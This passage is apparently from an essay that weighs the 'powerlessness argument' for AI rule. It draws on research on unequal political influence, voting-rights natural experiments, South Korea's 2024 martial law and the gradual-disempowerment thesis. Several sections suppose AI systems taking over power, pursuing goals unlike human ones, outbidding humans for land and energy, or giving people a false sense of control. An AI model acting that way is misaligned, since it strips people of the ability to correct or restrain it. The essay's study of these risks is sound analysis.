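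Each measure predicts policy fairly well on its own. Once the regression includes all three, the coefficient for average citizens falls to nearly zero. Its standard error is 0.08, so the data are compatible with no influence, or with a coefficient of up to about 0.19, a quarter of the coefficient for the affluent. If support among the affluent rises from one in five to four in five while the other measures stay neutral, the predicted chance of the policy passing rises from 18% to 45%. With the same rise among average citizens, the chance stays at about 30%.

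### What the coefficient means

The coefficient of 0.03 means that among policies the affluent and the interest groups liked equally, those more popular with average citizens were hardly more likely to pass. Overall, policies average citizens liked still passed more often than policies they disliked. Gilens and Page infer that average citizens often get what they want because they agree with people who have influence, rather than because they have influence themselves.

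The coefficient also does not measure the effect of elections. Pollsters surveyed voters and nonvoters alike, and asked about particular proposals. If politicians leave a popular pension scheme alone because they fear voters, the regression may capture little of that influence. Donors could also keep popular proposals from becoming serious enough for pollsters to ask about.

The affluent don't come close to controlling policy in these data either. All three measures together account for only about 7% of the variation in which policies passed. When both the affluent and the interest groups strongly favoured a change, it passed only 56% of the time. American institutions make change difficult for everybody. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it passed about 43% of the time.

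### Disputes over the statistics

The main difficulty is that average and affluent Americans want very similar things. Across the 1,779 policies, the correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. Gilens and Page lower this to 0.78 because they think some of the overlap comes from survey errors that affect both groups' answers. Either way, rather few cases show which group the government was following.

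Bashir (2015) tried to show that this overlap could produce the near-zero result by chance. He created artificial data in which average citizens influenced policy, with a true coefficient of 0.41, and ran a similar regression on it. In more than a fifth of his trials, their estimated influence was essentially zero.

The simulation supports less than it seems to. Bashir generated about 50,000 artificial datasets and kept only the 5% or so in which each measure, taken alone, predicted policy about as well as in the real data. A regression's coefficients depend on those separate relationships and on how closely the measures move together, so selecting datasets this way comes close to selecting the result. Without both this selection and a further step that shrank the true coefficients, fewer than 1% of the trials give a result near zero.

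Bashir's simpler points hold up better. If the coefficients of 0.03 and 0.76 are swapped, so that average citizens get the larger one, the model still predicts almost as many policy changes correctly. The data also count some decisions several times. At least nine questions concern the North American Free Trade Agreement, and each counts as a separate victory for the affluent.

The Cornell political scientist Peter Enns raises a more damaging objection in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026). He finds that the regression's results depend heavily on how much of the overlap one attributes to shared survey error. He thinks the estimate Gilens and Page use for that share is almost certainly too high, and that nobody can know the true figure. If he is right, their standard error of 0.08 greatly understates the result's uncertainty.

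### Who wins when the middle and the rich disagree

One way around the problem is to look only at policies on which the middle and the rich disagreed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, did this with the same 1,779 policies. Majorities of the middle and of the rich (again meaning the 90th percentile) were on the same side in 1,594 of them, or 89.6%. In the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%). Gilens and Page had written that a majority of citizens generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites, but in these cases the middle lost about as often as it won.

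But the count doesn't show that the middle has much influence. Of the 185 proposals, the middle favoured 78 and opposed 107, and 60 passed. Suppose the government had ignored both groups, so that every proposal had the same 32% chance of passing. The middle would still have won about 53% of the time, because it opposed most of the proposals and most proposals fail. It actually won 47% of the time. *Do the Affluent Override Average Americans?* (2020) tests many ways of defining disagreement and also concludes that win rates are an unreliable measure of influence.

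The rates at which proposals pass are more informative. Proposals that only the rich favoured passed 37% of the time, and proposals that only the middle favoured passed 26% of the time. That is a real advantage for the rich, though a modest one. Branham and colleagues also divided the policies according to whether majorities of the poor (the 10th percentile), the middle and the rich supported them:

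| Who favoured the change | Number of policies | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 546 | 23.8% |
| The poor only | 70 | 18.6% |
| The middle only | 24 | 37.5% |
| The rich only | 91 | 38.5% |
| The poor and the middle | 54 | 20.4% |
| The poor and the rich | 16 | 31.2% |
| The middle and the rich | 97 | 34.0% |
| All three | 881 | 40.0% |

Some of these groups are small, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. Still, proposals that only the poor wanted were adopted no more often than proposals that nobody wanted. Proposals that poor and middle-income people supported but the rich opposed were adopted less often than those that middle-income and rich people supported but the poor opposed.

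When the rich won, policy did not always move to the right. Of the proposals that passed with the rich in favor and the middle opposed, Branham and colleagues classed 15 as conservative, 8 as liberal, and the rest as neither. For example, the rich supported access to the abortion pill RU-486 when the middle opposed it.

Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where middle-income and affluent people differ, policy ends up about where it would be if politicians followed the middle and ignored the affluent. This is because the policies the middle likes most are usually also the ones the affluent like most. Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that people who get what they want through such agreement may benefit from a decision without having caused it.

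Gilens seems right about this, and the point matters for AI rule because a kind AI ruler might also agree with ordinary people about most things. Evidence that Americans mostly get the policies they want shows that they are fairly well governed, which is consistent with the powerlessness argument. Showing that they have collective power requires evidence that policy would have been different if they had wanted something else or had been unable to vote.

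### Simpson's paradox

Before his work with Page, Gilens reached the same conclusion by another method. He looked only at policies where support in two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points, and found that adoption followed the preferences of the affluent, not the poor. Enns (2026) shows that this method can make a group look powerless when it isn't.

The fault is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. In an invented example, among policies that the affluent like more than the poor do, 35% pass when 30% of the poor support them, and 45% pass when 60% do. Among policies that the affluent like less than the poor do, 15% pass when 50% of the poor support them, and 25% pass when 80% do. In both sets, policies with more support from the poor pass more often. But a single line fitted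 to all four points is almost flat, sloping slightly down, because the policies that the poor like most are mostly in the set that seldom passes.

Gilens's data fit this pattern. Gilens's method gives a coefficient of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns added a variable for which group liked the policy more, the coefficients became 0.33 and 0.31. Enns also generated artificial data in which both groups had exactly equal influence, and Gilens's method still gave about zero for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent.

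Enns does not claim that the poor therefore have influence. In another simulation, where politicians ignored the poor completely, his corrected method still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31 because their wishes overlap so much with those of the affluent. He concludes that these data can't show whether policy responds to any one income group. In his analysis, support among the public as a whole predicts policy at least as well as the positions of business groups do. But the public as a whole includes the affluent, so this result is only weak evidence about whether everyone else has influence.

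His correction doesn't explain why, at any given level of support among the poor, policies that the affluent liked more were considerably more likely to pass. That pattern is roughly what most people mean when they say that the rich have more influence. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this with Enns in an online exchange, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026). Enns replied that politicians don't know the gap between the two groups' opinions and would have no reason to act on it, so something else must explain the pattern. He also doubts that it always helps the affluent. In 1986, for instance, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor wanted to cut Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. A better chance of such a cut passing would not have helped the 83% of the affluent who didn't want it.

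Perhaps the groups that shape policy, such as large companies and very rich donors, happen to have views closer to those of the affluent. None of these studies can test that. Two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to reach the 90th percentile of income, and we can learn little about billionaires from their opinions. Gelman finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a great deal between the 90th percentile and the very top, and Enns agrees.

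Research on Europe gives a similar picture. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (2023) reports that policy in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden matches the preferences of affluent citizens much better than those of others. It follows Gilens's approach, so some of Enns's doubts also apply to it. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) used surveys on about 3,000 policy issues from a broader group of countries and found a smaller advantage for the rich. According to PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now*, the rich did better in almost every country studied, but the differences between countries were larger than those between rich and poor within them. Turnout, union membership and campaign finance rules did not explain why some countries were more unequal than others. *Poor choices?* (2025), which draws on close to 300,000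 respondents, still describes the causes of unequal representation as unclear.

This research makes it likely that richer people have more power than ordinary citizens, but it doesn't establish that ordinary citizens have no collective power, and it leaves the size of their share very uncertain. Better data on opinions might not settle the matter, because the two groups so often want the same thing. It is more useful to look at what happens when a large group of people gains the ability to vote effectively.

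### The Voting Rights Act

Until 1965, officials in much of the American South used literacy tests to keep black citizens from registering to vote. The Voting Rights Act suspended the tests and sent federal examiners to some of the worst places. In Mississippi, the share of eligible black adults who were registered rose from about 7% to about 60% in two years.

In *Valuing the Vote* (2014), the economists Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington asked whether southern states shifted funds toward counties where more people had gained the vote. They compared state funding for counties with large and small black populations, and tested whether the gap changed more after 1965 in states that had used literacy tests than in southern states that had not. A simple before-and-after comparison would have proved little, because governments were spending more on almost everything. Comparing the two groups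 of states also cancels out anything that helped heavily black counties across the whole South.

They found that turnout and state funding both grew more in the heavily black counties of the states that had used the tests. Their estimates imply that a 10% rise in a county's turnout brought roughly 10% more money from the state. Nearly all southern state legislators were still white at the time, so the new voters did not need representatives of their own race to get a response.

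The main doubt is whether something else changed in the same places at the same time. Southern schools were desegregating, federal money for poor districts had just become available, and schools received much of what the states gave to counties. If desegregation affected state budgets differently where the tests had been in use, some of the effect attributed to the vote could be due to desegregation. The states gave the money to county governments, whose white officials could spend it on white residents. The study is therefore better evidence that state politicians wanted those counties' votes than that black families received the full benefit.

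### Women's suffrage and child deaths

American women gained the vote at different times in different states. Wyoming granted it in 1869, many other western states followed, and the Nineteenth Amendment required the remaining states to do so in 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), the health economist Grant Miller used these dates to test whether spending and child deaths in each state departed from their earlier trends just after women could vote, compared with states where women's voting rights did not change that year.

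Local spending on public health rose by about 35% soon after suffrage. Health departments used the money for door-to-door campaigns that taught families hygiene, such as washing hands and boiling milk. Child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, which Miller estimates meant about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationally. The decline was only in deaths from infectious diseases that cleaner homes, food and water help to prevent, which makes an unrelated cause, such as rising incomes, less likely.

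Women may have won the vote where reformers were already gaining strength, and those reformers might have spent more on public health anyway. Miller's method accounts for steady differences between states, but not easily for a wave of reform that brought both changes at once. Spending rose suddenly, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Comparing states that adopted suffrage early with states that adopted it late can also mislead if the effects of suffrage grew over time.

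Politicians seem to have acted on how they expected women to vote before they had much evidence. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which paid for the care of mothers and infants, partly because members feared the new voters. By the end of the decade it was clear that women did not vote as a bloc, and Congress let the programme lapse. So a group can lose some of its power even though every member keeps her vote, if politicians stop believing that its members will vote together.

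### Electronic voting in Brazil

In Brazil, the change affected people who already had the legal right to vote. Until the late 1990s, voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. Many adults could barely read or write, and in elections for state legislatures about a quarter of the ballots were blank or invalid. Electronic machines then replaced paper ballots. Voters typed a number on a telephone-style keypad, saw the candidate's photograph and pressed a button to confirm.

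The economist Thomas Fujiwara studied the effects of Brazil's voting machines in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015). Brazil had too few machines for every town in the 1998 election, so in most states only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. A town with 40,000 voters is much like a town with 41,000, so a jump at the cutoff in the share of votes that were valid is almost certainly due to the machines. Fujiwara found a jump of about 12 percentage points. There was no jump in 1994, when every town used paper, or in 2002, when every town used machines. The gains were largest where many people had little education.

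In a state with 5 million voters, 12 percentage points would be 600,000 ballots. A candidate who won two-thirds of them would gain 200,000 votes on a rival, which is well worth changing policy for. These voters had more reason to care about public health care than richer Brazilians, who often paid for private doctors.

To see whether policy changed, Fujiwara compared states that had most of their voters in large municipalities, and so got most of their machines in 1998, with states that had to wait until 2002. He estimates that a complete switch to electronic voting raised the share of state budgets spent on health by 3.4 percentage points, or about a third. Among mothers with little education, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by about 7 percentage points, and the share of babies born underweight fell by about half a percentage point. He found no such improvement among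 better-educated mothers, whose ballots had mostly counted before the switch.

The evidence that spending changed is weaker than the evidence that valid votes did, because Brazil has only 27 states, counting the federal district, and states full of large towns differ from rural ones in many ways. But a rival theory would have to explain why health spending rose in the more urban states after 1998 and then in the more rural ones after 2002. The voting machines may also have made it harder for local bosses to rig the count, in which case part of the effect came from cleaner elections rather than from poor people's ballots.

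### Large collective power, unequally shared

In all three cases, each new voter had almost no chance of deciding an election, yet together their votes seem to have moved a great deal of money and probably saved many lives. So premise 1 of the powerlessness argument can be true of every member of a group that has considerable power. Since premise 2 counts only what each person could have changed alone, it implies that American women would have lost almost nothing if a court had taken the vote from all of them in 1921.

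These are favourable cases, however. Each group was large, wanted something fairly definite and had been so neglected that politicians could win its support with small concessions. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find an effect. A scattered group with no common demand would probably gain less from the vote, and a permanent minority might gain nothing. The groups also depended on people who already had power. Congress suspended the literacy tests, and male legislators had to approve women's suffrage.

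Collective power can also be used against people. Before 1965, white southerners used theirs to keep public money away from their black neighbours. Any list of what humans would lose under AI rule has to include this power, even the uses of it that nobody should regret losing.

Millidge could reply that the benefits were better health care and more money for schools, and that a capable AI might provide these without anyone voting. It might also have recognized the value of boiling milk sooner. The evidence can't rule this out, but it gives some reason to be cautious about premise 3, that life under AI rule would be at least as good as it is now. The men who governed American cities before women could vote had wives and children, and presumably didn't want infants to die. Yet they spent much less on preventing infant deaths than they did once women could vote. The vote made politicians pay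 attention to people they had overlooked but didn't wish to harm. Under AI rule, that attention would have to come from the AI's own motives.

### Whether people feel they have a say

In late 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveyed people in 30 countries about trust in government. On average, 53% of respondents thought the political system did not let people like them have a say in what the government does, while 30% thought it did. Among those who felt they had a say, 69% trusted their national government, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none.

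Similarly, in a 2024 Pew Research Center report on 24 countries, a median of 74% said that elected officials don't care what people like them think. In the United States in 2023, 70% of adults told Pew that the people in a congressional district have too little influence over their representative, and 80% said that large donors have too much.

These answers are poor evidence about who has power, though Millidge could cite them as a sign that ordinary people already agree with him. A respondent may take "people like you" to mean people of her class, region or party, and so answer about her group rather than herself. She may also say no because her side lost the last election, even if it came close and could win the next one. In 1921, many American mothers might have said that politicians didn't care what they thought, even as Congress was voting money for their children because it feared how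 the mothers would vote.

People can also overestimate how much control they have. An AI ruler that answered every letter thoughtfully might persuade nearly everyone that they had a say, even if nobody could overrule it. Surveys would then show a large increase in how much control people felt they had, when in fact they had lost all of it.

People's beliefs about their political power can nevertheless affect how much of it they have. Enns warns that mistaken claims about governments ignoring everyone but the affluent may discourage people from taking part in politics. If enough tenants or labourers don't vote because they have heard that their votes don't matter, politicians will have less reason to seek their support.

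## South Korea's martial law of 2024 and rulers' need for cooperation

Rulers of every kind need people to carry out orders every day, whereas politicians need people's votes only at elections. Soldiers have to turn up, clerks have to make payments, and workers have to produce whatever the state taxes. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president sent soldiers to seize the legislature. Many of them obeyed half-heartedly, and the attempt failed within hours. An AI ruler might not need anyone's obedience, which bears on premise 3 of the powerlessness argument, the forecast that ordinary people would live at least as well under AI rule as they do now.

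### From the declaration to the courts

Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative former prosecutor, narrowly won the presidency in 2022 and faced a National Assembly that his opponents controlled. Shortly before 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, he accused the opposition on television of anti-state activities and declared martial law, which no South Korean president had done for more than forty years. His decree banned political activity, including the Assembly's own sessions, and restricted the press.

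Under the 1987 constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. The outcome therefore depended on whether 151 members could reach the chamber and vote. Hundreds of troops, including special forces, went to the building, and police blocked the entrance, so some members climbed over the walls, as The Korea Times (2025) reported. Thousands of citizens came too, and some helped barricade the doors. Soldiers smashed windows and scuffled with the crowd, but nobody opened fire. At about 1 a.m., 190 members, including some from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon and his cabinet lifted it at about 4:30 a.m.

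The opposition first tried to impeach Yoon on 7 December, but nearly all of his party's members stayed away and the vote failed for lack of a quorum. A week later the motion passed by 204 votes to 85, four more than it needed. According to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*, 12 of the 204 came from Yoon's party. In January his guards turned away investigators who came to arrest him, and the investigators succeeded only on their second attempt, twelve days later. On 4 April 2025 all eight justices of the Constitutional Court agreed to remove him from office. KBS World's *'Grave Breach of Constitutional Order'* reports that they found he had used troops against the legislature and violated basic rights when there was no real emergency.

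A criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. An appeals court is due to rule on his appeal on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offences that included bypassing cabinet members before the declaration, falsifying the official proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest, according to Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Another court found that he had sent drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law. An appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's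 sentence to 23 years* (2026).

Prosecutors have also lost cases. In November 2026, the Supreme Court confirmed Yoon's acquittal on a perjury charge. The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) gives the reason as that suspicion alone cannot establish guilt. The same month, the court voted nine to three to overturn the conviction of Yoon's prime minister for helping to impose martial law, and sent the case back to a lower court. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the Democratic Party, now in power, accused the chief justice of a "judicial insurrection". These rulings are some evidence that the courts have power independent of the government, which badly wanted a different result.

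### Citizens, soldiers and the law

The Constitutional Court said the Assembly was able to vote promptly against martial law because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. The judges were rejecting the argument that martial law lasting only a few hours could not be a grave violation. They said other people's conduct did not make Yoon's any less serious.

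The motion to lift martial law passed with 39 votes to spare, so the soldiers could have defeated it by keeping out 40 of the 190 members who voted for it. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* describes troops hesitating in front of angry citizens who blocked them with their bare hands, which gave the members time to gather.

The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon's martial law claim* (2026) summarises the judgment from the criminal trial. The court believed senior officers who testified that Yoon had told them to break down the doors, by firing guns if necessary, and drag the members out. It also found that he had told one commander to carry on even if the motion passed, because he could declare martial law a second or third time. Yoon says that he only meant to warn the opposition, and the officers had an obvious motive to blame him. But if the court is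 right, the vote ended martial law only because enough of the people with weapons treated it as binding.

Other writers give more credit to institutions. Won argues in *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* that the Assembly's constitutional power to demand an end to martial law worked as a safeguard. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* emphasises the roles of the legislature and the judiciary. The country's history gives this view some support. In May 1980 General Chun Doo-hwan extended martial law, his troops closed the Assembly, and citizens of Gwangju rose against him. Soldiers killed many people there, and Chun stayed in power until 1988. Gwangju's citizens took far greater risks than the crowd of 2024, but they had no legislature that could vote and they faced soldiers willing to shoot.

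The law also affected how soldiers behaved in 2024. Elected governments had since imprisoned the men who seized power by force, and The Boston Globe points out that the young paratroopers had grown up learning this history from films and novels. Suppose a soldier expects ten years in prison if he obeys and the coup fails, and five years if he refuses and it succeeds. Real soldiers also have consciences, but even one who cares only about avoiding prison should refuse whenever he thinks the coup's chance of success is below two-thirds. A crowd at the doors, or a vote by unarmed people on live television, can lower that estimate for hundreds of soldiers at once.

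The police, however, did block the entrances, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon verdict reaffirms importance of Constitutional order* (2026) reports that the heads of the national and Seoul police were sentenced to 12 and 10 years in prison. The court gave Yoon life in prison rather than death partly because it saw signs of an attempt to restrain the use of force. The newspaper comments that ordinary soldiers had in effect shown that restraint for him.

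We can't sensibly divide the credit into percentages, because each cause depended on the others. Legislators needed the crowd and the soldiers to give them time to vote, and the soldiers needed a lawful way for the night to end. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, credits the citizens, the lukewarm troops, the opposition's speed and the support from both parties together. In the months that followed, the outcome depended mostly on legislators and judges. Large protests between the two impeachment votes may have changed some minds in Yoon's party, but his promise that week to "fight to the end" may have done as much to turn its members against him.

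### Refusing together

Adding or removing one protester or one reluctant soldier would almost certainly have made no difference that night, so Premise 1 is as true of them as it is of voters. Yet together they helped defeat a president who commanded the army. This kind of collective power also works between elections, and against a ruler who does not intend to hold another.

Pettit objected to La Boétie that a tyrant's subjects have no shared plan for withdrawing their obedience. In Seoul, the constitution provided most of a plan. It required the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's members voted for it, so people knew where the vote had to happen and how many members it needed. Opposition leaders used livestreams to ask people to come to the Assembly. If Yoon had already abolished it, the same people might have been just as angry but not known where to go.

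Rulers elsewhere have fallen when people stopped cooperating. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupying power or secede. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They think this is mainly because more people are willing to join a nonviolent campaign. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active members, about four times as many as the average violent one. A large and varied crowd is also more likely to include soldiers' friends and relatives, which makes soldiers more reluctant to attack it.

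These figures are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the study of Brazil's voting machines. People may choose peaceful methods where a government is already losing power, and protests that collapse early may be missing from the data. Still, governments have often given in to crowds that never threatened them with force, and a ruler who didn't depend on other people would have little reason to do that.

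In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from about 65% in the 1990s to below 34% after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8%. The average nonviolent campaign also became smaller, with peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth suggests that organisers have come to rely too heavily on street demonstrations, which are easy to arrange online, and too little on strikes and other ways of withholding cooperation. Governments have also become better at watching and dividing their opponents.

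So collective refusal was becoming less reliable before AI could do much of the work that people might refuse to do. South Korea was also an easier case than most in the data, because the crowd was defending a working democracy rather than trying to create one. A few thousand people in a country of 52 million were enough because they came to the right place within an hour or two.

### When rulers need fewer people

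*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from soldiers to the whole of society. It argues that economies, states and cultures stay reasonably close to what people want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human labour and thought. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because somebody pays her for her own work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour.

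Advanced AI would remove the second support and thereby weaken the first. Strikers have little leverage if AI systems can immediately take over their jobs. People who lose their wages have less to spend, so companies give less weight to what they want. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens feel represented, and those companies can use their wealth to influence the state. Elections might continue, but voters would have less leverage to make rulers honor the results. A president with an army of obedient machines could ignore a vote like the one in Seoul without relying on soldiers who might hesitate to carry out his orders.

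Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks and most activity comes to serve purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Millidge's comfortable future resembles relative disempowerment. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that life might be good for a long time before competition for some scarce resource led to absolute disempowerment.

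In this account, even history's worst governments depended on people, which left their subjects some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. That is true, but being needed has often protected people very badly. Slave owners depended entirely on the labour of slaves. Stalin's government needed peasants to grow grain, and millions of them starved to death while it took the grain. A ruler who needs someone's work has a reason to keep that person working, but he can do that by force as well as by decent treatment.

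In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti argues that people need both leverage and the ability to coordinate. He says the Soviet Union's literate population did not exploit its economic importance because the state watched and censored every means of communication, so people couldn't organise. The same explanation fits slaves and starving peasants.

Borretti thinks AI could take away people's leverage and their ability to coordinate even if everyone still had a job. If machines run the factories, people might work as podcasters, personal chefs or fitness instructors, and all of them could go on strike without threatening the state. A government could also assign a very capable AI analyst to each citizen and detect plans for a strike before it began.

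One difficulty for his account is that countries have become more democratic as their workers moved out of farms and factories into services. He answers that the remaining material work is just as vital as before. Services make up about four-fifths of the French economy, but a stoppage in the rest can still paralyse the country. He admits he doesn't much like this answer, because it is hard to falsify. If it is right, countries could remain democratic until machines replace the last essential workers, so no evidence from before then could count against it.

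States that depend on oil revenue provide a partial test. Several Gulf monarchies need relatively little labour or tax from their own citizens, who have few political rights but mostly live comfortably. This is good evidence for Millidge's view. Norway is also rich in oil and is still a democracy, though it was already a democracy when it found oil. But all these states depend on human soldiers, police and officials, so we can't learn from them how a government would behave if it needed nobody.

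### Comfort that depends on goodwill

Ordinary people now have some assurance that their government will treat them tolerably, because its leaders may wish them well and may also need their cooperation. Under AI rule, only goodwill would remain. Millidge hopes that AI systems would leave humans a small share of an enormous output, and they might. But if the systems' goals later changed, or had been different all along, people would gain no leverage by withholding cooperation, because the systems would not need it.

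This means that the median person's decent life today is weak support for premise 3, since governments now need her and her neighbours to cooperate. The premise could still be true, because a ruler with reliably good motives could be much better for people than a succession of selfish ones whom they can occasionally restrain.

The transition might also be rough. Governments tolerate disruptive protests today, Duvenaud says, partly because most people have jobs to go to and can't block roads every day. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, he expects that even democratic governments would restrict protest to survive. This would also be easier, because governments would no longer need people to move around freely and go to work.

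Designers could try to replace human reluctance by training AI soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. Such soldiers might have been more dependable than the troops in Seoul, since they wouldn't fear their commanders or have careers to protect. This could be a valuable safeguard in a country that humans still govern. Under AI rule, however, the systems that refused orders might share the goals of the systems that gave them, and citizens couldn't correct either.

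### The aristocrats' heirs

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, doubts that losing power in this way has to be bad for people. Like Millidge, he compares humans to aristocrats. He argues that aristocrats were individuals with their own interests rather than a single class determined to keep control. Some invested in industry and grew richer, and the rest of society gained a great deal. Barnett thinks humans could similarly prosper by trading with AI systems that had different goals and far more power.

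If AI systems do all work better than people, it is hard to see what people could offer in trade. Barnett answers that they would own land, businesses and investments, and live on the returns as pensioners do. He expects the law to protect this property. He points out that each of us is already helpless against the rest of humanity combined, but few people live in fear of everyone else robbing them.

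Duvenaud disputes the history. As far as he understands it, English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer, even though they began with the land and the political connections. If he is right, the comparison is less encouraging, but what happened to the aristocrats was still hardly a disaster.

The heirs of British aristocrats were safe partly because they kept the ordinary rights of citizens. An earl's grandson could vote, sue the government and look for a job. The judges and police officers who protected his property also owned property and relied on the same laws.

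Russian aristocrats lost power differently. After 1917 the Bolsheviks took their estates, and many fled or died. The constitution of 1918 denied the vote to anyone who lived on interest, rent or other income from property. Under AI rule, most humans would live on this kind of income or on payments from the state.

A comparison of two countries can't prove that equal citizenship made the difference. Russia had been through a war and a revolution, and its new rulers regarded the nobility as enemies, whereas AI systems need not regard humans that way. British aristocrats also remained useful because they had capital, education and connections, and their children could marry into industrial families. But most of these alternative explanations don't help Barnett's argument, because they too describe advantages that humans would lack if AI systems did everything better.

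One reason the rest of humanity can't easily rob one person is that it can't organise itself to do so, as Ingham and Lovett argued about crowds. Anyone who joined in would also have to worry about the police, and about becoming the next victim. Many separate AI systems with conflicting goals might be in a similar position. Each might want secure property rights for its own protection and hesitate to set a precedent by robbing humans. This is probably the best reason to be optimistic about a world of many AIs. But human societies have often protected some people's property while taking land from others, as European settlers did in America, and AI systems could presumably exclude humans from such protection just as easily.

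Barnett also thinks AIs might deserve moral consideration, in which case we should perhaps let them take over, as we let children grow up and run the world. If the AIs had lives that mattered, this could justify the loss of human power. But this differs from the powerlessness argument, because the loss could be justified and still be large.

### Does the argument need disobedient machines?

Some critics say that gradual disempowerment is not a separate danger. They argue that if AI systems did what their owners wanted, people could have AIs invest their savings, explain new laws and warn them if they were losing control. Voters and politicians would have strong reason to act on the warning. If people still lost power, either the AIs were misaligned, meaning they did not do what their owners wanted, or a few humans owned the important AIs and used them against everyone else.

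Defenders of the idea reply that it doesn't require anyone to disobey. A tax authority's AI might serve the tax authority faithfully, as Britain's tax officials work in the king's name without letting him decide how to spend the money. Competition could also lead people to make trades they would rather not face. A company director might let an AI run the firm because her rivals have done so, knowing that her successors will never be able to take back control. No AI would have deceived her, and she would get what she asked for.

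The critics seem right that truthful AI advisers would make an unnoticed slide less likely. They are less convincing when they assume that people who see a bad outcome coming can always agree to prevent it. Governments have long understood the dangers of arms races and have still struggled to stop them.

Duvenaud cites monarchs as another example of owners who slowly became figureheads. Critics object that English kings didn't lose their power slowly and peacefully. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and executed Charles I in 1649, a case Yoon's judges cited to show that a head of state can commit treason. The correction is fair, but the rebels could act because the king needed their taxes and service. The objection therefore supports the view that the powerful give way to people they depend on.

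The dispute is mainly about how people might lose control and how likely that is. If the critics are right that the real danger is a few people seizing power with AI's help, the median person would still lose the leverage that South Koreans used. Her comfort would depend on the goodwill of human rulers, just as it would depend on the goodwill of AIs under AI rule.

### Dispersed power

Some people value collective power for reasons other than joint authorship or freedom from domination. In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg defends democracy as the least dangerous political order available. He thinks its main advantage is that one class, group or individual is less likely to capture the state and run it for their own benefit. He sets aside the claim that self-government is good in itself, and thinks it would be a mistake to rely on that claim if another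 system began to produce better results.

The rival he has in mind is political meritocracy, which Daniel A. Bell defends in *The China Model* (2015) and in which officials rise by ability and choose their own successors. Bagg imagines that fifty years from now China leads the world in tackling environmental problems, war and global inequality, while the American Congress is still deadlocked. Americans could insist that at least they governed themselves, but he thinks this would begin to sound unconvincing.

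His own answer compares science, government bureaucracy and ruling meritocracy. Scientists choose their successors too, and have passed on prejudices about race and sex as a result. But science has no single centre, so dissenters could find a place to work and eventually correct some of those errors. People also have less reason to capture it, since most scientific questions don't affect who gets money and power. A government bureaucracy is centralised and does affect who gets them, but voters can replace the politicians above it. A ruling meritocracy is centralised too, and voters can't replace it. If its members become corrupt or merely blind to some group's interests, the people who suffer can only hope that their rulers will give up power voluntarily.

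South Korea shows the advantage of dispersed power rather clearly. As president, Yoon could give orders to the army, but he didn't control the courts, all of his own party, the Assembly or the crowd outside it. Each could obstruct him without the others' permission. Dispersed power also has drawbacks. The conflict with the legislature that Yoon gave as his excuse was real, and months of political turmoil followed his failure.

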